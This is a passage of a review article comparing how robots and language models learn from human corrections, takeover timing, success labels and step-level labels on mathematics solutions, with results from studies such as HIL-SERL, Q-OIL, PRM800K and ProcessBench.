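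The same trade-off affects speed. On the three insertion tasks in *Res-HIL*, HIL-SERL's successful attempts were faster than those of the residual method, which stays close to a policy that imitates people. When inserting a ventilation lid, HIL-SERL took 2.0 seconds and the residual method took 6.0. In *ReF-HIL*, removing the limit on how far the robot could depart from human actions raised its success rate at assembling gears from 95% to 100% and halved the average length of an attempt.

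### Corrections as uncertain evidence

Another way to use imperfect corrections is to trust some parts of them more than others. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, train a model to predict how an operator would correct each action that a vision-language-action model proposes, and how much such corrections vary for each joint of the arm. The policy pursues reward but must stay close to the predicted correction, and the limit is tighter for joints that people correct consistently. For D action dimensions, the measure of distance is

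ρ = (1/D) · Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where aᵢ is the policy's action in dimension i, hᵢ is the predicted human action, and σᵢ is the predicted spread of human corrections. On a phone-charging task, the measured spread differed by a factor of about three between the most and least consistent joints. Because the formula squares σᵢ, the same departure would count about nine times as much for the most consistent joint.

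BEE averaged 91.2% success on three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 38.8% for the model it started from. Copying corrections with DAgger reduced success on the phone-charging task from 90% to 63%. A policy trained on the raw corrections, without the model of their reliability, did much worse than BEE at hanging up a snack packet, a task on which the starting model never succeeded.

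Zhao and colleagues also tested HIL-SERL on the snack task and the simulated one, and it scored 0% on both. The operator had to control the robot more than 90% of the time. BEE started with a large model already trained on at least 200 demonstrations of each task, while HIL-SERL started with about 20 recorded episodes. The comparison therefore mostly shows how much a good starting policy helps on tasks that last up to a minute.

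### Success labels from 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* tested how much a policy that people have already corrected can improve from success and failure labels alone. The researchers first trained a policy on demonstrations for each of five tasks, then on human takeovers using HG-DAgger. After that, operators stopped correcting the robots and only labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, reset the scene and watched for danger.

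The method copies only successful attempts, but it uses the failures to decide which parts to practise more. It takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end of a failed attempt and searches the successful attempts for similar moments. The policy then trains more often on what the robot did at those moments. The method has no value function and does not try to find the step that caused the failure. If a crooked grip jammed a plug and the arm kept pushing until time ran out, the search would start from the jam, not the grip. The successful attempts would still contain good grips for the policy to copy.

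| Stage of training | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 36.3% |
| Human takeovers added | 81.0% |
| Success labels, no new corrections | 97.3% |

Corrections brought the larger gain in percentage points, while the final stage removed 86% of the remaining failures. The final policies also did better than the six human operators, who averaged about 81% performing the tasks by remote control. A policy that only copies its teachers has no way to select their better attempts or its own.

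The gain depended on having many robots and on the search. On packing a phone into its box, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% with 96 robots, but only to 86.7% with 16. With eight robots, the final policies were worse than the starting ones on this task and on assembling a stool. When the researchers used 16 robots and copied all successful attempts equally, success on the phone task fell to 64.2%. Success labels can therefore make a good policy worse if the successes do not cover the situations where it fails.

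The study also compared its method with RECAP, using corrections and data from several robots. RECAP scored 11.5 points lower on average and reached 75% on the phone task, slightly below the starting policy. The researchers ran their own version of RECAP on an older model for a single round. In Amin and colleagues' box-assembly experiment, successes per hour also fell in the first round before doubling in the second, so one round may not have been a fair test.

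### What each adds to the other

A success reward lets a robot improve on its teacher. Policies trained with HIL-SERL worked almost twice as fast as policies that copied similar corrections, and the fleet succeeded more often than its operators. The reward also makes the robot's unassisted attempts useful, because it identifies which ones are worth repeating. Corrections alone cannot do this, since an operator who does not intervene may have approved of the robot's action or missed a mistake.

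Corrections provide successes when the robot would rarely or never succeed on its own. On the dashboard task, training with the reward but without corrections produced no successes, which agrees with the proofs about tasks in which one wrong step spoils the result. Once the robot succeeds fairly often, as in the T-shirt and fleet experiments, success labels can replace many of the corrections.

Staying close to human behaviour can also preserve requirements that a success check misses. In the ventilation task, the robot had to insert one edge of the lid before the other to avoid damaging the parts. HIL-SERL sometimes pushed the lid straight through the opening. Iavorskaia and colleagues counted these insertions as failures, so it scored 84%; it would have scored 100% if they had ignored the order. HIL-SERL used human corrections only as experience for earning reward. The residual method also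 learned to imitate the corrections, started from a policy trained on correct insertions, and followed the order every time.

Robots that learn from outcomes instead of corrections still need human work, but of a different kind. During one working day, the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts, and people had to label every one and reset the scene. HIL-SERL needed one robot and an attentive operator for an hour or two on most tasks.

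## Studies of the people who intervene

Most methods that learn from takeovers rely on people to step in at the right moment and act well once they have control. RECAP, for example, marks every saved correction as a good action. Researchers who measured what operators do found that they often step in late and that many of their commands are no better than the robot's. Takeovers still help robots learn, but the benefit depends on when they start and end and on how the training uses them.

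### Eight operators and three simulated tasks

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues published the most detailed measurements in *Q-OIL* (November 2026). Eight people familiar with operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks that involved picking up, placing or assembling objects. The arm learned by HIL-SERL during each run, while the participant watched two camera views on a screen and could take over with a SpaceMouse. The 24 training runs contained about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps, and people controlled about 40,000 of the steps.

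To score these steps, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a reference policy for each task, rewarding only success. They also trained a Q-function, Q*, to estimate the future reward if the reference policy takes over after a given action. As in HIL-SERL, a later success is worth less, so Q* in effect measures how soon the reference policy would succeed.

A human action counted as better than the robot's if it had a higher Q* in the same situation, meaning the reference policy could finish sooner after it. Human actions were better in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. If people and the robot were equally good, the figure would be about 50%.

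The researchers also compared human actions with the best available ones by dividing the number of steps to success after the person's action by the number after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 in takeovers and 1.91 in human demonstrations. It exaggerates small mistakes near the goal, because a two-step delay doubles the ratio when success is two steps away but adds only 4% when it is 50 steps away. Taken as a whole, 83.0% of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30.1% left the robot further from success than when they began.

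Q* rewards only speed, so a slow, careful movement scores badly even if it is safer on a real robot. Its estimates may also be poor in situations that the reference policy rarely encountered. People may also have been following a different plan, such as grasping an object from the other side. Teegavarapu and colleagues give this difference in plans as the likely reason why the robots' final policies favored different actions from the human ones, although both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time.

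### What prompts a takeover

Takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the robot had stopped getting closer to success or had started moving further from it. The robot's action at the moment of takeover was usually no worse than its actions at other times. In the cable task, a person who intervened this way would step in after the plug had pushed against the rim for a while, rather than when the robot took the crooked grip that caused the jam.

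The evidence for this habit has limits. According to the study's protocol, participants intervened when they judged the robot's behaviour unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. If their instructions used similar words, the result partly reflects those instructions. Progress is also a weak predictor of takeovers. A model based on it detected 61% of takeovers in new data, but 82% of its alarms were false. Its best-fitting threshold was a drop in value of 0.158 over nine steps, which is a clear decline rather than a stall.

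### Not intervening is also information

An older idea is to use the timing of takeovers as part of the training data. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues first proposed this in 2020 and developed it in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). If a supervisor leaves the robot alone, its actions are presumably good enough, even if the supervisor would have chosen others. If the supervisor takes over, the actions just before were presumably bad. Supervision therefore produces step labels for nearly all of the robot's actions and corrections for some of them.

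Their method learns a cost for every action in every situation, subject to three rules:

- Actions that the supervisor let pass must cost less than a fixed threshold.
- Actions shortly before a takeover must cost more than the threshold.
- During a takeover, the supervisor's action must cost less than any alternative.

An example shows what the first two rules add. Suppose a car can turn left or right at a junction, and the left turn leads towards a ditch, where the driver always takes over and steers to safety. HG-DAgger keeps only the driver's steering. A policy that always turns left and then copies the rescue fits this data perfectly, although it needs rescuing on every trip. Labels on the steps before the takeover would penalize the left turn.

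Spencer and colleagues prove that the labels alone can be enough, so a robot can in principle learn to stay out of trouble from someone who only presses an emergency stop, provided that some available policy can satisfy the labels.

They tested the full method on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to take a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions from 223 steps of expert control, compared with 311 for their method. However, HG-DAgger's final steering was about 60% jerkier because it had trained largely on abrupt rescues. In simulation, an expert who intervened too eagerly kept the car from making informative mistakes, and one who rarely intervened taught it too little. When the expert was a program that judged similar situations inconsistently, both methods stopped improving early.

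### Late takeovers

A supervisor's silence means approval only if the supervisor would have noticed a mistake promptly. The robot also learns little about avoiding the original mistake from a late takeover, like the one at the jam in the cable task.

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured how much delayed interventions reduce HG-DAgger's performance on a simulated humanoid. They used a program as the expert and equal amounts of data for each delay length. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. Attempts ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

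In their driving simulations, where people were the experts, delays happened without any prompting. Sometimes the driver didn't react in time, and sometimes the driver waited to see whether the car would recover. The 30 steps before a late takeover therefore contain a mixture of harmless and harmful actions, and training worked poorly when the researchers labelled all of them as bad. Instead, they asked the driver to rate each takeover:

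1. The car had made a minor mistake.
2. It had made a serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
3. It was about to crash or leave the road.
4. The takeover came too late.

The method uses the ratings to compare stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover counts as worse than one that didn't, provided the driver was at least as tolerant during the stretch with the takeover. This condition is needed because the more tolerant a driver is, the larger the errors must be to prompt a takeover. From many such comparisons, the method learns a cost for each action and trains the policy to avoid high-cost ones.

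The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Scenario | Takeovers copied (HG-DAgger) | With good and bad labels (Spencer and colleagues) | With ratings of lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85 | 100 | 34 |
| Roundabout | 36 | 30 | 24 |
| Intersection | 45 | 44 | 40 |

The large gain on the highway required careful ratings and more than 2,200 takeovers. When the researchers replaced the drivers' ratings with the tolerance level they had asked the drivers to aim for, failures rose to 58%.

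### Taking over before the mistake

Operators could avoid intervening late if they knew what the robot was about to do. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), a person sees the robot's predicted path and decides whether to take over before the robot follows it. The method was first tried in simulation. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) brought the approach to a real arm. The operator wears a headset that draws the gripper's planned movement for the next 1.5 seconds in the workspace.

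During a takeover, the policy keeps proposing movements, but the robot doesn't carry them out. The software pairs each rejected proposal with the correction, the movement the robot actually made next from the same position. Training then pushes the policy to make the correction more likely than the rejected proposal.

This method, PHIL, averaged 70.3% success over four tasks with different numbers of demonstrations, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger with ordinary takeovers. To separate the effect of early timing from that of the new training, Jiang and colleagues tested each combination with the smallest sets of demonstrations and five corrected attempts per task. The success rates below are percentages averaged over the four tasks. The starting policy averaged 16%.

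| Corrections | Copied (HG-DAgger) | Paired with rejected proposals (PHIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37 | 31 |
| Early | 40 | 54 |
| Two early and three ordinary attempts | 52 | 12 |

Copying early takeovers hardly improved the policy, and the pairs helped only when the takeovers were early. Mixing the two kinds of correction gave the best result for copying but made PHIL perform worse than the starting policy. PHIL therefore seems to depend on operators who always correct early.

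Early corrections had a clearer effect on how the robot moved. In 120 successful attempts, policies that copied ordinary takeovers made 214 recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong, compared with 21 for policies that copied early takeovers. The recovery data that Hu and colleagues found so useful in RaC may therefore also teach a policy to back up and try again when it has no reason to.

### When to hand control back

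Operators can also keep control for too long. In *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026), software decides both when a person takes over and when control returns to the policy. The software stores camera images and actions from all the training recordings. As the robot works, the software searches for stored moments that resemble the current view and checks whether the robot's next planned actions resemble the actions recorded then. After two poor matches in a row, it gives control to the operator. The policy keeps planning in the background and gets control back after two good matches.

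They compared this with manual switching on seven tasks for a two-armed robot, with two rounds of takeovers and 25 trials per task. They trained a third policy on ten extra full demonstrations of each task.

| Added data | Human control time per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.9% |
| Ten full demonstrations | 466 seconds | 56.0% |
| Takeovers, operator switches | 180 seconds | 68.6% |
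| Takeovers, software switches | 123 seconds | 80.0% |

Automatic switching used about 74% less added control time than the demonstrations, but manual switching already used 61% less. Tang and Zhi argue that operators tend to keep control after the robot has recovered, which adds examples of situations the policy can already handle. Manual switching did better on two of the seven tasks, by one trial each.

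These times exclude watching and waiting. Software that reliably calls for help could let one person look after several robots, but the experiment did not test this. The evidence for reliability comes from one task, in which the researchers moved a box by 5 cm in ten attempts and left it alone in ten others. The software called the operator in all ten attempts with a moved box and in none of the others. Two older systems called unnecessarily in 80% to 90% of the undisturbed attempts.

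### Teachers without training

People with no background in robotics rarely appear in these experiments. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) studied 34 of them, but as demonstrators rather than supervisors who take over control. Each used a gamepad to teach a simulated racing car and decided when to stop teaching. Half gave only demonstrations, while the other half could also write instructions, such as "Stay within the grey track", which a language model turned into the structure of the policy.

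The two groups' cars were about equally fast on the track they had practised on, but the group with instructions used 44% less demonstration data. Its cars were faster on new tracks, from unusual starting positions and with random disturbances to the controls. Sessions averaged 36 minutes with instructions and 28 without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The participants could not tell how well their cars would do on new tracks. Those who wrote instructions rated their cars more highly on the familiar track, but the two groups had similar expectations for new ones. This matters for corrections too, because a supervisor who stops intervening makes the same kind of judgement.

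*BlenDAgger* (2026) had 14 non-experts correct a real robot and asked them about the experience in questionnaires. In some trials they supervised an improved policy, but it had been trained on experts' data, not the participants' corrections. How much a robot would learn from untrained people's takeovers remains largely unmeasured.

### How much a few operators can tell us

Teegavarapu and colleagues found the same patterns in all eight of their participants, which makes it unlikely that one odd operator produced them. But eight people are too few to show how much operators vary. If one operator in ten made corrections worse than the robot's own actions, a random sample of eight would include no such operator 43% of the time.

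Even a few operators can differ widely in how much they intervene. Ai and colleagues had three people with different amounts of experience teach a robot to hang up a mug, with 75 attempts each. One controlled 34.6% of the steps in the first round, about twice as much as the others. All three intervened less as the policy improved.

*Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) compared corrections made with a keyboard, a virtual-reality controller and a second arm that the operator moves by hand. Corrections took the least time with the second arm, especially on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which requires precise placement. The SpaceMouse or the flat screen, rather than the operators' judgement, may therefore explain some of the poor commands in the *Q-OIL* study.

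*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses a much larger data set on timing, with 3,585 corrections from 120 people. Their first corrections came at all stages of the robot's movement. The participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed preset paths, so the data cannot show what it would have learned from their corrections.

### Training on imperfect corrections

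Operators like these produced the large gains in the earlier robot experiments, so corrections don't have to be optimal to be useful. Poor corrections are riskiest for methods that copy every human command, because their training includes no signal for which commands to ignore.

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this risk with simulated experts of varying skill. HG-DAgger was competitive with the other methods when the expert always succeeded, but it fell behind as the expert got worse. Their method, Q-OIL, gives the robot a small bonus for actions taken during takeovers, so it tries similar actions but can abandon them if they don't lead to success. The bonus appears less often in the training data as takeovers become rarer.

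A bonus of this kind could easily reinforce the mistakes that lead to a takeover. If a crooked grip causes a jam, and the jam leads to a takeover that earns a bonus, the robot could learn to grip crookedly. Q-OIL avoids this by using two Q-functions. One includes the bonus and guides the policy, while the other leaves it out and supplies the estimates of future reward, so the steps before the takeover never get credit for the bonus.

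Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 trials on a two-armed task, putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. The same training without the bonus never succeeded, although people controlled 25% of the steps, compared with 18% for Q-OIL. *ROVE* (2026) also treats takeovers as a mixture of good and bad actions, for humanoid robots that are hard to operate.

The choice of simulated expert can change which method appears to work best. HG-DAgger did relatively well with an expert that reacted to each bad action, while HIL-SERL did better with one that intervened at random. On two tasks, only the expert that reacted to lost progress produced the same ranking of six methods as four real people did. Rankings from simulations in which a program intervenes promptly and skilfully, as in the test of SeRA, may therefore not hold for human operators.

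## Mathematics experiments with labels on each step

Robot studies rarely collect step labels without corrections. Language model researchers have collected such labels since 2022, mostly on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer and a person can check each line. In these experiments, step labels have helped somewhat in choosing a correct answer and much more in finding the line where a solution goes wrong.

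### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the system chose one by majority vote on the answer or with the help of a reward model.

The experiments measured two error rates. The first is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. The second, called trace error, is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. People judged the steps for 200 correctly answered problems per system. One solution reached the correct answer of 12 face masks but contained the wrong step "there are 2 days in a day".

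The paper's headline result, a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%, does not compare process with outcome supervision. The 14.0% is from PaLM-540B, an earlier and much larger model from other researchers, which was given only a few worked examples in its prompt. The 3.4% is from the last system in the table below, which used an outcome reward model both in training and to choose its solutions. The table gives error rates in per cent.

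| What the solver learned from | What chose the solution | Wrong final answer | Wrong step, among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
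| Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Human worked solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |

Solvers that learned from final answers got nearly as many answers right as those that copied human solutions, but they made many more reasoning errors. Uesato and colleagues count copying as process supervision, although the human solutions are demonstrations, not step labels. Only the comparison between the fourth and fifth rows isolates the effect of human step labels, with a trace error of 4.4% without them and 3.5% with them. That difference is too small to mean much, because the first figure could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.3% and the second from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on whether one rater or both had to see an error.

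The outcome reward model did so well because it had largely learned to judge steps. Although it was trained on final-answer labels, its predictions agreed with them only 77% of the time, compared with 85% for the human step labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

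### Collecting 800,000 labels

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, from the MATH collection, and a stronger model, GPT-4. Their data set, PRM800K, covers solutions to about 12,000 problems. The labellers knew each problem's final answer but did not see a worked solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards one method.

In the first phase, labellers judged several possible next steps at a time and could write their own if all of them were bad, so they could correct the reasoning as well as judge it. This worked poorly because some solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress, while others needed constant human help. Only about 5% of the labels come from this phase. Afterwards, labellers saw complete solutions and stopped labelling at the first bad step.

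Stopping at the first mistake also made the comparison with outcome supervision fairer. Both methods give the reward model the same information about a correct solution, which is that every step is right. For a wrong solution, both show that there is a mistake, and the step labels add only its location. The two methods also take a person a similar amount of work, because checking a solution without an answer key means looking for its first mistake.

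Most of the solutions that labellers saw had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model. The reward model had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these solutions, so the labels were likely to be useful training data. Lightman and colleagues collected the labels in ten rounds and retrained the reward model between rounds.

### Choosing the best of many solutions

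They tested their reward models with best-of-N selection, in which a solver writes N solutions to a problem and a scorer picks one. A solution's score is the product of its step scores. For example, if a model writes five solutions to the equation 10 − 2(x − 3) = 4, whose answer is x = 6, the scorer multiplies the step scores within each solution and picks the solution with the highest product.

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Answer |
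|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.12, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.98, 0.20, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.16 | 0 |
| C | 0.97, 0.10, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.08 | 0 |
| D | 0.98, 0.95, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.87 | 6 |
| E | 0.99, 0.15, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.04 | 6 |

Solutions A to C contain the sign error in line 2, and E contains two sign errors that cancel. A majority vote picks the answer 0, three to two, while the process reward model picks solution D. If the model had picked E, the problem would still have counted as solved, because best-of-N tests normally check only the final answer.

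Multiplying the step scores slightly penalises long solutions. With a score of 0.98 on every step, a five-step solution gets 0.90 and a 15-step solution gets 0.74. Using the lowest step score instead of the product made little difference (77.6% of problems solved rather than 78.2%).

The main test used 500 problems that neither reward model had trained on, with 1,860 solutions to each.

| Method | MATH problems solved, best of 1,860 | Science and competition exam questions solved, best of 100 |
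|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The process reward model's advantage grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse as the number increased, because a larger pool is more likely to include a wrong solution that it scores highly. The process reward model did not get worse on these problems, though it also made mistakes. In one case it marked as correct the claim that a sequence repeats every 12 terms, when it actually repeats every 10.

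The solver's only training on these problems taught it to write solutions line by line. The 78.2% result comes from having this fixed solver make 1,860 attempts at each problem and the scorer pick one. The scorer can only pick a correct solution if the solver has written one, but it can find one even when correct solutions are rare. On one trigonometry problem, the solver succeeded about 0.1% of the time, or roughly twice in 1,860 attempts, and the scorer picked a valid solution. OpenAI's announcement of the result, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes process supervision as training a model to produce reasoning that people endorse, but in this experiment only the scorer learned from the labels.

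### The same solutions with different labels

As Lightman and colleagues point out, the large comparison is flawed because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome model had about ten times as many, drawn at random, while the process model had mostly convincing wrong ones. Final-answer checks also mislabel solutions like E as correct.

To remove these differences, they trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions and changed only the labels. The large process reward model took the place of human labellers and supplied labels in two ways:

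- **Step labels** marked each step as right or wrong, up to the first mistake.
- **Whole-solution labels** marked a solution as correct only if every step was right.

A third set of labels came from checking the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every data set size, from one to 200 solutions per problem. Whole-solution labels from the large model came second, clearly ahead of final-answer checks.

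The first two kinds of label come from the same judgements and differ only in whether they reveal where the mistake is. The gap between them is therefore good evidence that knowing the location helps, as one would expect if credit assignment is the difficulty. The gap between the second and third shows how much solutions like E harm outcome supervision.

Lightman and colleagues also used this set-up to test their method for choosing which solutions to label. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions selected for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and the rest were the highest-scoring of those that remained. They estimate that this was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions. Retraining the small model during labelling, as they had done with the human labels, was unstable and brought no further gain.

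These results may explain why Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference in final answers. They had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, and in the smaller experiment, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. The type of problem also matters, because school word problems take fewer steps, so an outcome label leaves fewer steps where the mistake could be.

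### Step labels without people

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with an automatic method that generates eight continuations from each step. The step's soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer, while its hard label marks the step as good if at least one continuation does.

They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained their process reward models on the hard labels. When choosing among 256 solutions per problem, these models raised accuracy on MATH by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points over outcome reward models, depending on the solver. On GSM8K the gain was 0.7 to 1.4 points.

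Wang and colleagues define a good step by its potential to lead to the right answer, not by whether it is correct. In the algebra example, one of the eight continuations from the faulty line 2 corrected the error and reached x = 6, so the hard label for line 2 is "good". A correct line can also be labeled "bad" if the problem is so hard that all eight continuations fail to reach the right answer. The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations, since a stronger model reaches the right answer from more faulty steps.

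The proofs about advantages suggest that a step's promise may be what matters for training a solver, but it can mislead a reader who wants to know which line is wrong.

### Tests that ask where the error is

Best-of-N tests cannot reveal this problem because they do not check the steps. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore built *ProcessBench*, a test in which a system must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 language models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two sources of Olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. People with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the errors.

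The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of a system's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones. A system that accepts every solution scores zero. One scorer trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels accepted 95% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but found the error in 4% of the flawed ones, so it scored 7.7.

Human markers also found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The warning from Uesato and colleagues therefore applies within mathematics as well. A label based on the answer is a much less reliable guide to the steps on Olympiad problems than on school problems.

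*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up study by the same group, the Qwen team at Alibaba. The team trained similar scorers on labels from different sources and tested each scorer on both jobs. For answer selection, they averaged the share of problems solved across seven problem sets, with eight solutions to choose from for each problem.

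| Source of step labels | Training examples | Answers right, best of 8 | *ProcessBench* score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge (same new data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The last three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The scorer trained on human labels had the least data and was the best at finding errors, but it was the weakest of the three at selecting answers. The differences in answer selection are small, however, and all four scorers did worse than a majority vote, which got 66.2%.

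The second and third rows give the fairest comparison between two kinds of label because only they use the same solutions. The human labels were for different solutions, written by a different model. The larger set of continuation labels scored higher than the human labels on GSM8K (74.0 to 68.2) but much lower on Omni-MATH (19.8 to 44.3). Promise seems to approximate correctness well on easy problems but poorly on hard ones.

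Part of the reversal comes from the best-of-N test. A strict scorer that rejects a right answer because of a bad step loses a point if it then picks a wrong answer, while a lenient scorer keeps the point. Zhang and colleagues also found that several published process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step more than 40% of the time. Since the lowest score has the most influence on the product, these models were in practice scoring the answer. For scorers trained on continuations, the last step's score alone worked better than the product of all the scores. Each estimate of future success already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying the estimates counts the same evidence repeatedly.

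Zhang and colleagues got much better results by combining two automatic sources of labels. They kept a solution only if the continuations and a judge model placed the first error at the same step. This removed about 60% of the data, yet the scorer trained on the remainder found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. They then built larger scorers in the same way. The version with 72 billion parameters scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 38.9 for an outcome reward model of the same size. The two were almost level in answer selection, at 69.3% and 68.9%.

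### Errors put in on purpose

In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of mistakes, including circular arguments, missing conditions and redundant steps. They had GPT-4o insert errors into PRM800K solutions that human labellers had approved. Volunteers checked 10% of the 6,216 results and found more than 92% of the changes to be sound. Unlike the errors in *ProcessBench*, these are artificial and may differ from the ones that solvers make.

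On a scale where random guessing gets 50, people scored 83.8. The best language models, which were told to check each step but not specially trained to do so, scored 68.8, and the best trained scorer, the Qwen team's larger one, scored 68.2. Many scorers were strongly biased towards approving steps. One accepted 95% of correct steps but rejected only 13% of wrong ones. Redundant steps were especially hard to catch, and the larger Qwen scorer got 50.4 on them, about the same as guessing. This is partly a matter of definition, since a redundant step can still be correct.

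Song and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a scorer's rank on their test and its rank in best-of-8 selection. This agrees with the Qwen results, but it is weak evidence because the comparison covers only seven scorers, whose best-of-8 results are all within 2.4 percentage points of each other.

### How far people agree

All of these comparisons treat human labels as the standard. People agree well on some solutions and poorly on others. In the training data of Uesato and colleagues, two annotators named the same first mistake 92% of the time. These were the more reliable annotators, since only 21 of 91 candidates passed the entry test and the researchers later discarded the work of four of those who passed. The labelled problems were also ones the solver usually got wrong.

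On solutions with a right answer, annotators agreed 87% of the time about whether the reasoning contained a mistake. Most of these solutions had no mistake, so annotators would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Their agreement was 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually has a clear-cut cause, while a flaw in a solution with a right answer can be subtle. The ranges for their trace error rates are so wide because the rates depend on these less certain judgements.

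When a solution contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, a step label could catch the mistake and an answer check could not, but people are also least sure how to label the steps in these solutions. PRM800K mostly avoids this problem because only about 14% of its solutions end in a right answer. Lightman and colleagues accepted only labellers who agreed with them on at least 75% of trial questions, and they kept testing the labellers during the work.

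Harder problems reduce agreement further, even among experts. *ProcessBench* kept a solution only if three annotators named the same step, with up to two more annotators added if the first three disagreed, and it still discarded about 30% of the solutions. The first three annotators had all agreed on 66.7% of the flawed solutions kept from GSM8K but only 47.8% of those from the harder Omni-MATH, although they could consult a reference solution. The discarded cases may well have been the hardest, so scores on the test probably overstate how well a system would do on all solutions.

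### A fifth of the labels, plus outcomes

Human labels that stop at the first mistake also leave out any later correction, which is a drawback for newer models because they often notice and repair their own errors partway through a solution. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a scorer that allows for these repairs. It needed only 20% of PRM800K, plus a larger set of solutions labelled simply as right or wrong overall.

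For each step t, the scorer estimates two probabilities. The break probability, bₜ, is the chance that the step introduces an error into reasoning that was sound. The repair probability, rₜ, is the chance that it fixes reasoning that was faulty. If pₜ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step t, then

pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)rₜ

Suppose p is 0.98 after line 1 of the algebra. The sign error in line 2 has a break probability of 0.90 and a repair probability of 0.05, so p falls to about 0.10. If line 3 continues from the wrong equation, with a break probability of 0.02 and a repair probability of 0.03, p stays low, at 0.12. If line 3 instead identifies the error and corrects the equation to 16 − 2x = 4, the repair probability might be 0.90, and p recovers to 0.91.

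Step labels train p at the steps that people marked, and outcome labels train it at the last step. Because the last value depends on all the earlier ones, an outcome label also adjusts the break and repair estimates at earlier steps. When Gan and colleagues blocked this effect, the *ProcessBench* score fell by 4 points.

They also trained the scorer with each kind of label alone. The answer selection results here are averages over six solvers and five values of N, from 8 to 128, on the 500 MATH test problems.

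| Labels used | Answers right, best of N | *ProcessBench* score |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0% | 58.3 |
| Outcomes only | 74.2% | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4% | 65.8 |

Adding step labels to outcome labels hardly changed answer selection, but it raised the error-finding score by 9.6 points. The outcome labels were unusually clean because another reward model had helped to filter out some solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. These labels therefore probably carried some information about the steps. The step labels might have mattered more if the outcome labels had come from ordinary answer checks.

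### What current scorers can do

*ProcessBench* allows a rough comparison across these projects. Gan and colleagues measured the smaller Qwen scorer at 70.5, while its developers report 73.5, so small differences between scores from different papers mean little.

| System | Labels it trained on | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* scorer, 7 billion parameters | Continuations | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
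| PRM800K scorer, 7 billion | People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
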